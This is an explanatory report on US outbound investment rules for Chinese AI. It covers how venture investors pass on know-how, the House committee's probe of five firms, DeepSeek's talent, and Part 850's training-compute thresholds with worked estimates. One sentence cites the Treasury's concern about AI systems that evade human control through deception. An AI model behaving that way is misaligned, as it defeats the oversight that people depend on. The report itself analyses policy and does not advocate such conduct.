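# Outbound Investment Restrictions on AI as a Barrier to Know-How Transfer

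## What outbound investment restrictions are and how know-how travels with money

An outbound investment restriction limits what a country's own people and companies may invest in abroad. The United States has had one for advanced technology since 2 January 2025, when a Treasury regulation, Part 850, took effect. It forbids Americans to make certain investments in Chinese companies that work on artificial intelligence (AI), semiconductors or quantum technology, and requires them to report certain others to the Treasury. Congress gave the program a statutory basis in December 2025 through the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act, or COINS Act. The US Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026) proposes replacing Part 850 with a much broader rule, Part 851, and is open for public comment until 7 December 2026.

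China has plenty of money, as the American officials who designed the program said. They wanted to hold back know-how, the practical managerial or technical knowledge that people pass on mainly by working together. They chose to regulate investment because, in their account, know-how often travels with money. Whether limiting capital also limits know-how depends on how the knowledge moves, which varies a good deal from one kind of investor to another.

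### The gap between export controls and inbound screening

Before 2025 the United States had two main tools for keeping sensitive technology from rivals. One is inbound screening, which covers foreign investment in American companies. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of U.S. Outbound Investment to China* (2026), the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a panel of government agencies, reviews a small subset of these deals, mostly mergers and acquisitions that could give a foreign buyer control of an American business. CFIUS can review a Chinese company's bid for a chip designer in Texas, but not an American fund's purchase of a fifth of a chip designer in Shanghai.

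The other tool is export controls, through which the Commerce Department restricts exports of sensitive goods, software and technology, where "technology" means technical information such as designs and specifications. These controls work best on things officials can describe in a list. An investor who shows a founder how to organize a research group, or who finds the company a good head of engineering, usually exports nothing on any list. In *A New National Security Instrument*, Emily Benson and Gregory Allen of CSIS, a Washington think tank, called the lack of any authority over outbound investment a "conspicuous missing piece" and defined American capital for this purpose as "both funding and know-how".

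CFIUS examines deals one by one, but under the outbound program (Part 850) no official reviews an investment before it happens. The American investor must find out what the foreign company does and then determine whether the law prohibits the deal, requires a report or does neither.

Congress and two administrations took several years to arrive at outbound investment restrictions. According to the Congressional Research Service, lawmakers drafting the 2018 law that strengthened CFIUS also considered outbound provisions, but diluted or dropped them, partly under pressure from business, and tightened export controls instead. Some later bills would have required only notice of a deal, some would have banned investment in key sectors, and one would have set up a case-by-case review nicknamed a "reverse CFIUS". None became law, and their failure built support for executive action, according to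 the law firm Gibson Dunn's *Much Ado About Outbound*. Senate text accompanying the spending bill for fiscal 2023 gave the Treasury 60 days to report on what an outbound program would need. In July 2023 the Senate voted 91 to 6 for an amendment by Senators Bob Casey and John Cornyn that would have required notice of deals but banned none. Two weeks later President Biden went further by executive order, and the Treasury spent the next fifteen months turning the order into a regulation.

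### The theory in Executive Order 14105

Biden signed the White House's *Executive Order 14105* (2023) on 9 August 2023. It argues that some American investments may speed up the development of sensitive technology in certain countries and make its success more likely. According to the order, these countries pursue long-term strategies to advance technologies that their armed forces and intelligence services need, and they remove the barriers between civilian and military industry, so that progress in a commercial laboratory can end up in a weapon. They also exploit, or can exploit, American investments, which bring "intangible benefits" that help companies succeed.

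The order lists the intangible benefits as greater standing and prominence, help with management, investor and talent networks, access to markets, and easier access to further financing. An annex names China, together with Hong Kong and Macau, as the only "country of concern".

Biden identified the threat itself as China's technological advance, and found that American investments "risk exacerbating" it. They would do so through their intangible benefits. The order gives no example of a Chinese company that had advanced because of an American investor's help, and the phrase "or have the ability to exploit" meant its drafters did not have to give one.

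In the White House's *Background Press Call by Senior Administration Officials Previewing Executive Order* (2023), a journalist asked why it should matter whether a Chinese company was private or publicly traded if the aim was to stop Americans from funding it. "Ultimately, China doesn't need our money," one official replied, explaining that the country exports more capital than it takes in. The official said China lacks know-how, which tends to come with particular kinds of investment. Venture capital and private equity firms, for example, introduce founders to experts and connect the companies they own with one another. Someone who buys shares on the Chinese stock market provides money but not necessarily anything else, so the administration already had in mind an exemption for publicly traded securities.

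Some supporters of restrictions disagree with this. Representative Mike Gallagher, who then chaired the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, complained in a letter to the White House that America had "funded" China's military buildup and given the party access to American capital markets. He put American holdings in Chinese firms with military ties at over $200 billion, an estimate that CSIS thought nearly impossible to confirm. In October 2026 Craig Singleton of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, told the Associated Press that capital can speed up military-relevant capabilities "just as surely as technology transfer can" (Wiseman and Tang, 2026, *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments*).

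The disagreement affects which investments a rule should cover. If know-how is the danger, as Part 850 assumes, a rule can leave passive shareholders alone and concentrate on investors who get involved. But an exemption for listed shares lets through a large part of the money, which matters if money is the danger. Benson and Allen, who supported the new tool, also thought the American effect on Chinese AI development was "minimal", though they gave no figures.

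### How a venture fund works

A venture capital fund is a pool of money for buying shares in young private companies, most of which will fail and a few of which may grow enormously. General partners run the fund. They choose the companies, negotiate the terms, sit on boards and take founders' phone calls. Most of the money comes from limited partners, such as pension funds, university endowments and rich families, who do not manage the fund and may never meet anyone from the companies it invests in.

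The companies in which the fund holds shares are its portfolio companies. A young company usually raises money in rounds, a year or two apart, and money that an existing investor adds in a later round is called follow-on funding. The fund profits when a company lists on a stock exchange or a buyer takes it over, so general partners have a strong reason to help, which a hired consultant lacks.

This division of labor matters because the general partner is the one who can pass on know-how. US Treasury's *Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products* (2024), which contains Part 850 and the reasons for it, largely follows the division. If an American pension fund invests in an American venture fund, and the venture fund then buys shares in a Chinese company within the rule's scope, the rule covers the share purchase but not the pension fund's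 investment itself.

Investors can also start helping a company before they own any shares. Many early investments are loans or other interests that convert into shares later. One commenter on the draft rule told the Treasury that venture firms generally start giving non-monetary help as soon as they acquire such an interest, so the later conversion brings the company nothing extra. The Treasury still covered both the acquisition and the conversion, at least for interests acquired after the rule took effect, because it thought exempting conversions would create a loophole. But if the commenter was right, a restriction that applies only at conversion comes after much of the know-how has already passed to the company.

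### What each channel carries

A board seat gives an investor a vote on budgets, strategy and senior appointments, and a regular look at the company's plans. An observer also sees the plans but cannot vote. A director who has watched other AI developers waste money can share general know-how about AI, such as by warning against an oversized training run or a line of research that failed elsewhere. But a director attends only a handful of meetings a year and does not write code, so how much know-how a director passes on depends a good deal on whether they are a former research engineer or a financier.

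Management advice is the most ordinary form of help and the least technical. The Institute for Security and Technology's *White House Releases Outbound Investment Executive Order* (2023) gives "the ability to scale" as an example of the know-how that American investors bring. Scaling a company means hiring fast without losing control, building a sales team, and setting prices. An AI developer needs these skills about as much as a food-delivery company does, and they don't include knowing how to train a model. Although investors have some reason to overstate their help, most of what one venture investor describes in Coding VC's *Behind the Scenes at a VC Fund, Part 2* is also business advice: benchmarks for pay and customer turnover, comments on the website, and fundraising tips.

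Recruiting is different because it moves technical know-how in its most complete form. Much of what an AI laboratory knows about training large models is never published. It consists of habits and judgments that people learn by doing the work, such as how to spot a failing run early or which shortcuts do damage later. An investor who persuades such a person to join a company brings that knowledge to the company. Coding VC notes that a talk with an investor sometimes convinces a hesitant candidate to join. However, the investor is only a go-between, and a company with a good reputation and enough money can often recruit the same person without help.

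How much know-how a company gains from an investor's introduction depends on whom it meets. A new customer brings revenue and perhaps useful feedback on the product. Another company in the investor's portfolio may offer much more know-how if it also develops AI, because its engineers have faced the same problems and may be willing to discuss them with a company that shares a shareholder. Introductions to outside experts, which the White House official singled out, can be just as valuable.

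Follow-on funding is mostly just money, but a well-known investor who invests again also signals to others that the company is worth backing. The order describes this benefit as standing and access to further financing. In AI, more money can also help a developer build know-how that nobody handed over, because engineers learn by running experiments on large models, and those experiments are expensive. This is probably the best argument for Singleton's view that capital matters in itself. The argument is weaker where Chinese or other foreign investors would have supplied the same sum.

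The most direct channel is joint engineering, in which people from both sides work on the same system. It is more typical of large corporations than of venture funds. American companies have set up research centers, factories and joint ventures in China, some of them with the Chinese state as a partner, and the Congressional Research Service notes that Chinese policy requires foreign firms to transfer technology as a condition of selling or operating there. The Council on Foreign Relations' *President Biden Has Banned Some U.S. Investment in China* reports that analysts have long warned that the Communist Party presses foreign investors to share intellectual property. The Treasury covered joint ventures in Part 850 because their structure gives the American side both the opportunity and the incentive to pass benefits on. Export controls are also most effective against this channel, since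 joint engineering often involves designs and software that officials can list.

Compared with these channels, the list in the executive order seems weighted toward general business help. Standing, management help, market access and financing all help a company grow, but only the talent networks plainly carry technical knowledge about AI, and joint engineering is not listed. The theory can still hold, because a company that grows faster can hire better people and pay for more experiments. But the list suggests that a typical venture investor mostly helps a company move faster.

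### Training compute

A regulator cannot measure know-how, so the Treasury needed another way to decide which AI developers were advanced enough to matter. Part 850 classifies AI systems partly by their purpose and partly by their training compute, the total number of computational operations used to train the model. Training means running a model through large amounts of data and adjusting its internal numbers until its answers improve, and every adjustment takes arithmetic. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second performs about 8.6 × 10^19 in a day, so a thousand of them running for a hundred days perform about 8.6 × 10^24.

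The count is useful because, with methods held equal, more training compute generally produces a more capable model. A developer can also estimate it, and an investor can ask about it. But it measures the size of the company's training run, not what an investor taught the company or might teach it. It can even mislead on that point, since engineers with better know-how can often reach the same performance with fewer operations.

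### A rule about deals

The US Treasury's Part 850 regulates covered transactions, such as buying shares or forming a joint venture. Giving a Chinese company access to expertise or contacts is not a covered transaction. While the rule was being drafted, one commenter argued that the Treasury was really trying to regulate access to expertise and professional networks. The commenter wrote that this would be "sharing of information", and that the emergency-powers law behind the rule does not let a president restrict it. The Treasury denied that it was trying to regulate such access.

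The reply was legally sound but awkward for the theory behind the program. Officials had justified the program by the help that comes with money, but the rule covers that help only when it accompanies an investment. The Treasury's treatment of stock market listings is an example. An American bank that buys shares in a Chinese AI developer to resell them at its listing may have made a covered transaction, in part because the purchase comes with prominence, management help and contacts. A bank that takes no shares and provides only an ancillary service for the same listing has not, even though its advice to the company might be identical. Export controls could still apply to specific technology on a control list, but not to the rest of the advice. China has taken a different approach. Its tighter supervision of outbound investment also extends to transfers of technology and talent abroad, according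 to *中国政府が対外投資への監督強化へ* (2026), an article on the Japanese business site 東洋経済オンライン.

Judging what an American restriction achieved in a given case requires knowing which channels were open between the investor and the Chinese company, which of them the restriction closed, and whether the know-how had another route. Suppose an American fund gives up a planned purchase of shares in a Beijing developer. The fund gets no board seat, and its general partner no longer has a reason to spend time on the company's problems. If a fund in Abu Dhabi buys the shares instead, the developer still gets the money. If the developer then hires an engineer with five years' experience at an American laboratory, it may learn more from that engineer than it would have from the American fund, and the hire requires no investment.

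## American venture investors in Chinese AI before 2025

Until January 2025, American funds could buy shares in most private Chinese AI companies without seeking the US government's approval or notifying it. Many did, so their investments are the obvious test of the Treasury rule's (Part 850) premise that American investors bring Chinese developers know-how as well as money. Researchers have a fair idea of who invested and in what. They know much less about what the investors taught the companies, and the known examples are mostly about running a business.

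### How much of the money was American

In early 2023 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University published a count of American deals in Chinese AI from 2015 to 2021, based on Crunchbase, a commercial database of investment rounds. CSET found that 167 American investors took part in 401 deals, or 17 percent of all 2,299 deals in Chinese AI companies. The deals with at least one American investor raised $40.2 billion for 251 companies, which was 37 percent of the $110 billion raised by all Chinese AI companies.

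American investors supplied less than 37 percent of the money, perhaps much less. CSET knew how much each deal raised but not how much each investor contributed. If an American fund put $5 million into a $100 million round, CSET counted the whole $100 million toward the $40.2 billion total.

Deals with an American investor were also larger, averaging about $100 million against about $37 million for those without one. These averages divide the total money by the number of deals, and a database like Crunchbase lacks the sums for some deals. According to KrASIA's *China AI startups draw early funding from U.S. investors*, an American investor's endorsement helps a company raise more money at home and abroad, which may explain the difference. If so, American investors attracted capital beyond what they supplied themselves. But they may have joined rounds that would have been large anyway, since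 a well-known fund can often choose among the most promising companies.

Ninety-one percent of the American deals were at venture stages, which include a company's first small funding rounds. This probably matters more for know-how transfer than the amounts invested, because a company with six employees has more to learn from an investor than one about to list on a stock exchange.

Chinese companies also had other sources of money. Among deals with no American investor, Chinese investors acting alone made 92 percent by number and at least 71 percent by value. This is consistent with the White House official's remark that China does not need American money, but it does not show whether a Chinese fund could have given the same help.

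CSET's researchers wrote that American funders pass "tacit expertise" to the companies they back, and that early investors in particular provide mentorship, coaching, name recognition and contacts, but they did not measure this transfer. Crunchbase records who joined a round, not whether the investor advised the company afterwards, so the 401 deals are at most opportunities to pass on know-how. CSET was therefore cautious in its advice to Washington. It wanted the government to decide what a restriction should achieve and to run a pilot program for collecting data, because officials could not yet monitor these investments properly. It was more willing to act on companies already on the Commerce Department's Entity List, an export blacklist, and recommended a way to stop American investment in them.

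### Five firms under investigation

Mike Gallagher's House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) looked at far fewer investors but questioned them directly. For *The CCP's Investors* (2024), it asked GGV Capital, GSR Ventures, Qualcomm Ventures, Walden International and Sequoia Capital about their investments in Chinese AI and semiconductors, and interviewed senior executives at several of them. The committee said in a press release (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2024) that it began with firms that public data placed among the leading American investors in Chinese AI.

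The firms' answers were incomplete. One firm said its staff in China were "scared to death" of handing over even basic information about its funds. GSR declined to give exact amounts for several companies, citing Chinese data privacy rules.

The committee found at least $3 billion of investment in Chinese companies that had ties to the military or to human rights abuses, or that strengthened China's semiconductor industry. AI companies received more than $1.9 billion of this. The committee sorted them into groups. The sums below are minimums because some amounts are missing.

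| Group of AI companies | Number | Known investment |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance, the owner of TikTok | 1 | $1,412 million |
| On US blacklists over military ties | 4 | $197 million |
| Other suppliers or partners of the Chinese military | 13 | $154 million |
| On US blacklists over human rights abuses | 5 | $138 million |
| Links to surveillance or forced labor | 3 | $24 million |
| Generative AI | 2 | $32 million |

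ByteDance accounts for nearly three-quarters of the $1.9 billion. About half a billion dollars went to the 25 companies in the next four groups. Several of these are only loosely AI companies, including two space companies, a genomics company and a maker of equipment for cotton farmers. Some of the investments are also old. GGV bought into Alibaba in 2003 and had sold its stake by 2012, years before the first large language models.

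The committee mostly chose companies for their links to the military or to repression, so its totals do not measure how much of China's AI sector Americans funded. The committee noted that this selection makes the totals understate American investment. One of the smaller venture firms had put more than $700 million into Chinese semiconductors and AI since 2010, and the report includes only a fraction of that.

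Apart from ByteDance, the committee's findings include almost no developers of large general-purpose models. The committee found only two investments in generative AI. One was in Surreal, a deepfake start-up that has since moved to Los Angeles. The other was in Moonshot AI, in which Sequoia's China arm invested $30 million starting in March 2023, the year Moonshot was founded. According to a news report that the committee quotes, core members of Moonshot's founding team had helped develop Google's Gemini and Bard, as well as the Chinese models Pangu and Wudao. Sequoia may well have helped Moonshot hire people or raise its next round, but the founders knew a good deal about training large models before Sequoia invested.

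Not all of the money was American. The committee counted investments from yuan funds as well as dollar funds, and Sequoia told it that the yuan funds of its China arm had no American limited partners. The committee included yuan funds because they often shared general partners, professional networks and a name with the dollar funds, and so could pass on the same expertise. This makes sense if know-how is the concern, but founders in Beijing who asked an American investor for advice may often have received it from a Chinese financier based nearby. By 2014 roughly half of GGV's partners reportedly worked in China, where, according to one of its managing partners, people considered it a local firm. Neil Shen, who ran Sequoia's China arm, sat on the Communist Party's standing advisory body.

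### What the firms did besides paying

Much of the help the committee documented was with business abroad. GGV listed introductions for "China internet giants looking to the US" among its achievements of 2014, and one of its portfolio companies said that GGV's American partners brought Chinese start-ups to Silicon Valley and connected them with people there. After the US government opened an investigation into TikTok in 2020, the Sequoia partner Doug Leone reportedly pressed officials to find a way for the app to keep operating in America. This help was valuable to ByteDance but unrelated to how it builds its software.

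The investors spent more of their time helping with management. Walden told the committee that young companies often have no revenue yet and expect their investors to advise them on growth, whereas late-stage funds pick companies mainly by their financial record. GGV set up a finance training program with Tsinghua University. One GGV partner described himself as "a part time therapist" who counsels founders through decisions such as lay-offs.

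Several investors also held board seats. GSR had one at Moqi, which makes fingerprint scanners, and Shen sat on the boards of ByteDance and the cybersecurity company Qihoo 360. He stayed on Qihoo's board until 2020, five years after Sequoia's China arm had withdrawn its American money by selling its dollar stake. The China arm kept part of its yuan stake.

The committee's fullest account of one investor's work covers Lip-Bu Tan, the founder of Walden, and his involvement with Chinese chip companies. Tan, who had also been chief executive of Cadence, an American maker of chip design software, sat on the boards of the chip manufacturer SMIC and the equipment maker AMEC. He has said that he advised AMEC on strategy, business planning and team building, introduced new shareholders and partners, and helped it develop customers. All of this is business help, although someone with his background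 could also have taught the company a good deal about technology, and Chinese-language descriptions of Walden state that it "assists in technology transfer".

Of the help these investors gave, recruiting came closest to transferring technical know-how. Walden told the committee that it often helps its companies identify talent, and GGV has a team that helps its own companies recruit. Staff from GGV, GSR, Walden and Sequoia's China arm also took part in a start-up competition run by the venture arm of the Thousand Talents Plan, a Chinese state program for attracting experts from abroad. But Walden and GGV described their help with hiring in general terms and did not say whom they had placed at which companies.

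The committee concluded that American investments were "critical to the early growth and success" of some of China's largest AI and semiconductor companies, but it did not compare them with similar Chinese companies that had no American investors. It showed that these companies received money and help and then did well, which would also be true if the investors were merely good at choosing companies that would have succeeded anyway. In internal memos, the investment firms GGV and Walden listed actual or likely support from the Chinese government as a reason to invest, and a company with that support might have grown about as fast with a Chinese shareholder.

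### Whether investors change the companies they fund

Economists who study venture capital have struggled to separate the effect of a fund's advice from the effect of its choice of companies. A fund that picks companies with good prospects will have a good record even if its advice is useless, so comparing companies with and without venture money may only measure the fund's skill at selection.

Hellmann and Puri (2002), in *Venture Capital and the Professionalization of Start-Up Firms*, made such a comparison using hand-collected data on Silicon Valley start-ups. They found links between venture capital and several signs of professional management, including human resource policies, stock option plans and the hiring of a vice president for marketing. Companies with venture capital were also more likely to replace the founder with an outside chief executive, and they did so sooner. Some founders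 agreed to go, while other replacements looked hostile.

Selection could explain part of this, because funds may prefer founders who already intend to hire professionals. It explains the hostile replacements less well, since few founders plan to lose control of their company. The findings support the executive order's claim that investors help with management. They do not concern technology, although a stock option plan may help an AI developer keep engineers from leaving for a rival.

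In *The Impact of Venture Capital Monitoring*, Bernstein, Giroud and Townsend avoided the selection problem by studying new airline routes, which changed how much attention investors could give companies they had already chosen. They did this instead of comparing companies that had investors with companies that did not. For example, Anesta, a drug company in Salt Lake City, already had an investor in Cambridge, Massachusetts, when Delta introduced a direct flight from Boston in 1988. The fastest route had previously included a stop in Chicago, so the new flight made visits easier.

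Anesta's patents might have increased after 1988 for some other reason, so the authors compared the change at companies like Anesta with the change at companies whose investors had not gained a faster route. A local boom could still mislead them by bringing both new flights and new inventions to Salt Lake City. Systemed, another drug company there, had an investor in New York, which already had direct flights. If Systemed's patents rose as well, the Boston flight was probably not the cause. In full, for company i, investor j and year t, they estimated

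y_ijt = β·T_ijt + γ·X_ijt + α_ij + (company's city × year) + (investor's city × year) + ε_ijt

The outcome y is a measure such as the logarithm of the number of patents. T is 1 once a new route has shortened the trip and 0 otherwise, and X is the company's age and stage of development. The term α_ij removes the permanent characteristics of each pair, including the distance between them, and the two city-by-year terms remove local booms and slumps at both ends. ε is the unexplained remainder. The coefficient of interest, β, measures the effect of the shorter trip.

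The sample covers 22,986 American companies and 3,158 lead investors between 1977 and 2006. New airline routes shortened the round trip for 1,131 pairs of investor and company by an average of 126 minutes. Afterwards the companies produced 3.1 percent more patents, and each patent received 5.8 percent more citations, a common measure of an invention's importance. Their chance of going public in a given year rose by about one percentage point. Most of the effects appeared one to two years after the route opened, with no sign of them beforehand, and they came mainly from lead investors, who are usually the most involved. The results also held for routes that airlines opened because of a merger or a new hub, reasons unrelated to any one start-up.

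Bernstein and his co-authors could not observe venture investors' visits to companies, so they surveyed investors, and 306 replied. Of these, 83 percent agreed they would visit a company more often if a direct flight replaced an indirect one. The median respondent visited each company six times a year.

The 3.1 percent gain came from saving only two hours of travel. A restriction that stops an investment removes the whole relationship, so the loss could be much larger. The study can't be used to estimate how much larger, because every company in it kept its investor.

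The paper also doesn't show what happened on the visits. An investor might have contributed a technical idea, ended a hopeless project or pushed out a weak head of research, and any of these could have led to more patents. The paper calls the activity "monitoring", which suggests supervision more than teaching. Patents are also a poor measure of know-how in AI, since laboratories keep much of it unpublished.

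If help depends on visits, as these results suggest, a partner in California was badly placed to help a company in Beijing. The useful visits probably came from the firms' offices in China, such as the one GGV opened in 2005. A rule that binds Americans can cut those offices off from their American parent firms, but it does not necessarily stop their staff from advising founders, and Sequoia's China arm has operated as a separate firm since 2023.

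Two works that the House committee cites deal more directly with foreign venture investors. One found that companies with a foreign venture investor are more likely to list on foreign markets and to work with prestigious law firms, bankers and accountants. These benefits concern standing and market access, and some of the difference may again be due to selection, since a foreign fund is likely to favor a company that already hopes to list abroad. The other is Anton Malkin's 2021 study of how China built its venture capital industry. Malkin writes that foreign funds originally supplied both the expertise and the capital, but that yuan funds now manage the vast majority of the money.

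Judging by Malkin's account, the most important know-how foreign investors passed on seems to have been how to run a venture fund. Chinese investors now have this know-how and can use it to help the next AI developer without foreign investors. A restriction that began in 2025 cannot undo that transfer, although American firms may still have better contacts abroad.

### DeepSeek

DeepSeek, one of the best-known Chinese AI developers, became famous without venture investors. Liang Wenfeng founded it in 2023 and funded it through his hedge fund, High-Flyer. According to HAI, Stanford's AI institute, the release of DeepSeek's R1 and V3 models unsettled markets and challenged assumptions about American superiority. Much of the debate that followed was about how little computation the models had needed, but researchers at the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford, studied the people who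 built them.

Zegart and Johnston (2025), in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, traced where the researchers who wrote five DeepSeek papers had studied and worked. DeepSeek published the papers between January 2024 and February 2025, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Hoover Institution at Stanford Analyzes 201 Researchers*. A Hoover Institution newsletter reports that Zegart and Johnston could establish the backgrounds of 201 researchers with confidence, of whom 171 were currently affiliated with a Chinese institution and 15 with an American one. More than half had never left China to study or work, according to a passage from the study quoted in The Washington Times (2025). Nearly a quarter had some experience at American institutions, and almost 70 percent of those now work in China.

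They were also established researchers. Zegart and Johnston identified a "key team" of 31 top contributors, who averaged more than 1,500 citations each. The median was only about 700, so a few heavily cited people raised the average considerably.

Johnston and Zegart's later update, *DeepSeek AI and the Great Talent Competition*, counted 80 DeepSeek researchers with any American affiliation. They were the most accomplished in the pool, averaging 4,108 citations, and most are now in China. Thirteen researchers had spent five years or more in the United States. Most of them also went back, and a longer stay did not make people more likely to remain.

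Limits on outbound investment do not affect this route, because these researchers learned as students and employees. However, citations measure academic standing and do not show who solved which problem at DeepSeek. More than half of the original group had trained and worked only in China, so American laboratories cannot be the main source of all of the company's know-how.

DeepSeek has since closed its first outside round, in June 2026, according to *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure* (Dina, 2026). Liang put in a controlling share himself, and the internet company Tencent and the battery maker CATL were the top backers. A second round followed in the autumn. In October, Radar Digital's *DeepSeek reportedly raised US$ 15 billion with Tencent and CATL* put it at $15 billion and cited a Reuters report that the deal still awaited formal completion. DeepSeek had published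 no details by 20 November, but Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* named investors listed in company registration records, including Tencent and CATL again, the phone companies China Mobile and China Telecom, and financial investors such as Boyu Capital, IDG Capital and Legend Capital.

The June round alone was more than three times the $1.9 billion that the House committee traced from five American firms to Chinese AI companies over two decades. At least for a developer this famous, American money is easy to replace. The rounds are weaker evidence about whether American advice is too, because Liang kept control and so was probably looking for capital, and perhaps for business with his new shareholders, more than for advice on running a laboratory.

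DeepSeek's success without outside investors does not show that investors' help is worthless to other companies. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, already ran a hedge fund, so before he hired his first AI researcher he had money and management experience, two of the main things a venture investor offers. A young scientist leaving a university to start a company usually has neither, and might gain a great deal from an investor who can supply both. DeepSeek is also well known because it succeeded. A fair test would have to include the little-known self-funded Chinese developers that hired badly or ran out of money.

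DeepSeek disproves the stronger claim that a Chinese developer needs American investors to build a leading model. Unlike DeepSeek, Moonshot accepted money from Sequoia's China arm in its first year, and it soon released a chatbot that a Chinese newspaper praised for the length of text it could handle. Moonshot might have grown more slowly without that investor. But its founders, like DeepSeek's most-cited researchers, had gained their skills in universities and other companies' laboratories, where no investment rule applied.

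## Where the compute thresholds fall

An American fund that wanted shares in DeepSeek in early 2025 would have had to find out how many computational operations the company had used to train its models. Part 850 sets three thresholds for this number. If a Chinese company develops an AI system trained with more than 10^23 operations, the investor must notify the Treasury of the deal, and above 10^25 the rule prohibits it. For systems trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA and protein sequences, the prohibition begins above 10^24. The rule also covers some systems below these thresholds because of their purpose, such as military use.

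A thousand chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second would pass the notice threshold of 10^23 operations in about 28 hours at full speed. Real training runs are slower, but a small company can still reach that threshold by renting chips for a few days. The general prohibition applies at a hundred times as much computation.

### How the Treasury chose the numbers

The US Treasury's first outline of the rule, in August 2023, classified AI systems by their use. Some commenters urged the Treasury to cover the most powerful models too, and to define them by technical measures. In July 2024 the Treasury published a draft rule with several candidate figures for each compute threshold.

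| Type of system | Consequence | Candidates in July 2024 | Final threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any AI system | Notice | 10^23, 10^24 or 10^25 | 10^23 |
| Any AI system | Prohibition | 10^24, 10^25 or 10^26 | 10^25 |
| Trained mainly on biological sequences | Prohibition | 10^23 or 10^24 | 10^24 |

No commenter expressed a preference among the three notice figures. For the general prohibition, several asked for 10^26, partly because President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used that number. One pointed out that some widely available commercial models had already used 10^25. The US-China Business Council (2024), which represents American companies that do business in China, wanted the Treasury to re-evaluate any threshold over time so that it would cover only the most advanced applications.

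A prohibition at 10^26 would have covered almost nothing. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computation behind AI models, the first model in its data to pass 10^26 was Grok-3, from the American company xAI. It came out in February 2025, three months after the Treasury published the final rule.

The US Treasury explained its final figures mainly by which models they would cover. It chose 10^23 for notices after counting the publicly known Chinese models above that level, and described that figure as the lower end of the large models released so far. For the prohibition, it considered the number, nature and origin of the models at each candidate level, and how computing power might grow. It concluded that 10^25 covered a number of Chinese models whose scale and capability mattered for national security.

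The thresholds therefore reflect the models that existed in 2024. The US Treasury had listed dangers it associated with powerful models, including help designing chemical or biological weapons, cyberattacks, and systems that evade human control through deception. But it gave the same list for all three candidate figures and did not argue that any of these abilities appears at 10^25 but not at 10^24. Commenters on the biological threshold raised a similar problem. One wanted those models to require only a notice, arguing that the relationship between training compute and biological risk was inconclusive, but the Treasury kept the prohibition.

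### Estimating a model's compute

Anyone who knows a model's size and the amount of data it learned from can estimate its training compute with a short formula:

operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the internal numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the pieces of text, often parts of words, that the model reads. For every token, the computer multiplies by each parameter and adds up the results, which takes about two operations per parameter. Working out how to adjust each parameter takes about four more. Only active parameters count because many recent models use a small part of themselves for any one token. DeepSeek-V3, for example, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion at a time. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the estimate is

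6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24

This is 33 times the notice threshold but only a third of the prohibition threshold. DeepSeek released the model a week before Part 850 took effect. Under the compute thresholds alone, an American fund could have bought shares in the company if the founder had been willing to sell and the fund had notified the Treasury.

Three other Chinese developers have published the figures needed for the same calculation.

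| Model | Developer | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated operations | Result on compute alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | DeepSeek | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | Notice |
| Kimi K2 (2025) | Moonshot | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 | Notice |
| Pangu Ultra (2025) | Huawei | 135 billion | 13.2 trillion | 1.07 × 10^25 | Prohibition |
| GLM-5 (2026) | Zhipu | 40 billion | 28.5 trillion | 6.8 × 10^24 | Notice |

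Pangu Ultra exceeds the prohibition threshold by only 7 percent. It uses all its parameters for every token, so training it took three times as many operations as training DeepSeek-V3, even though it is a much smaller model and was trained on less text. If the Treasury had set the prohibition threshold at 10^24 operations, all four models would have exceeded it.

Epoch AI has also published a list, from about mid-2025, of 33 models that it estimates used at least 10^25 operations. Four are Chinese: ByteDance's Doubao-pro at 2.5 × 10^25, Zhipu's GLM-4 at 1.2 × 10^25 and GLM-4-Plus at 3.6 × 10^25, and Huawei's Pangu Ultra. For most of these the compute threshold makes no difference, because Part 850 also prohibits any covered transaction with a company on the Commerce Department's Entity List if the company does any of the listed technology work, even work that would otherwise require only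 a notice. Huawei has been on the Entity List since 2019 and Zhipu since January 2025. Of the three developers, only ByteDance was off limits under the compute threshold but not under the Entity List rule.

The biological threshold may cover even less. The US Treasury wrote that its prohibition thresholds covered Chinese models trained mainly on biological data, but it named none. One of the largest known examples is xTrimoPGLM, a protein model from the Beijing company BioMap and Tsinghua University. It has 100 billion parameters and was trained on a trillion tokens, which took about 6 × 10^23 operations. This model would have triggered a prohibition on investment under the other threshold Treasury considered, 10^23 operations, but under the final one it triggers only a notice requirement.

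### When the developer does not publish the figures

Without a token count, an outsider can estimate training compute by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and the length of the run, but the estimate is easy to get wrong. DeepSeek reported that training V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours. The chips can perform roughly 10^15 operations a second at the precision usually quoted, which gives a total of almost exactly 10^25, the prohibition threshold. But chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips, and training V3 took only about a third of that total. An investor who ignored the waiting time would have thought the deal was on the edge of a ban.

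If the developer publishes nothing about its hardware either, Epoch AI estimates compute from the model's test scores. It fits a curve to models whose compute and scores are both known, then reads off the compute that would normally produce the new model's scores. In tests on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, the method gave 1.5 × 10^25 when the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24, an error large enough to move the model from the notice band into the prohibition. Epoch AI could not rule out that another 22 models had also passed 10^25, and it cautions elsewhere that it may cover Chinese models less well than others.

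An investor is in a better position, since it can ask the company before investing. Part 850 calls for a "reasonable and diligent inquiry", including seeking information and contractual assurances from the company. But a company that wants American money has an incentive to report a compute figure below the threshold, and investors have little incentive to question the figure if they want the deal. The Treasury could check it later only if someone had kept the training records.

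### Whether compute tracks know-how

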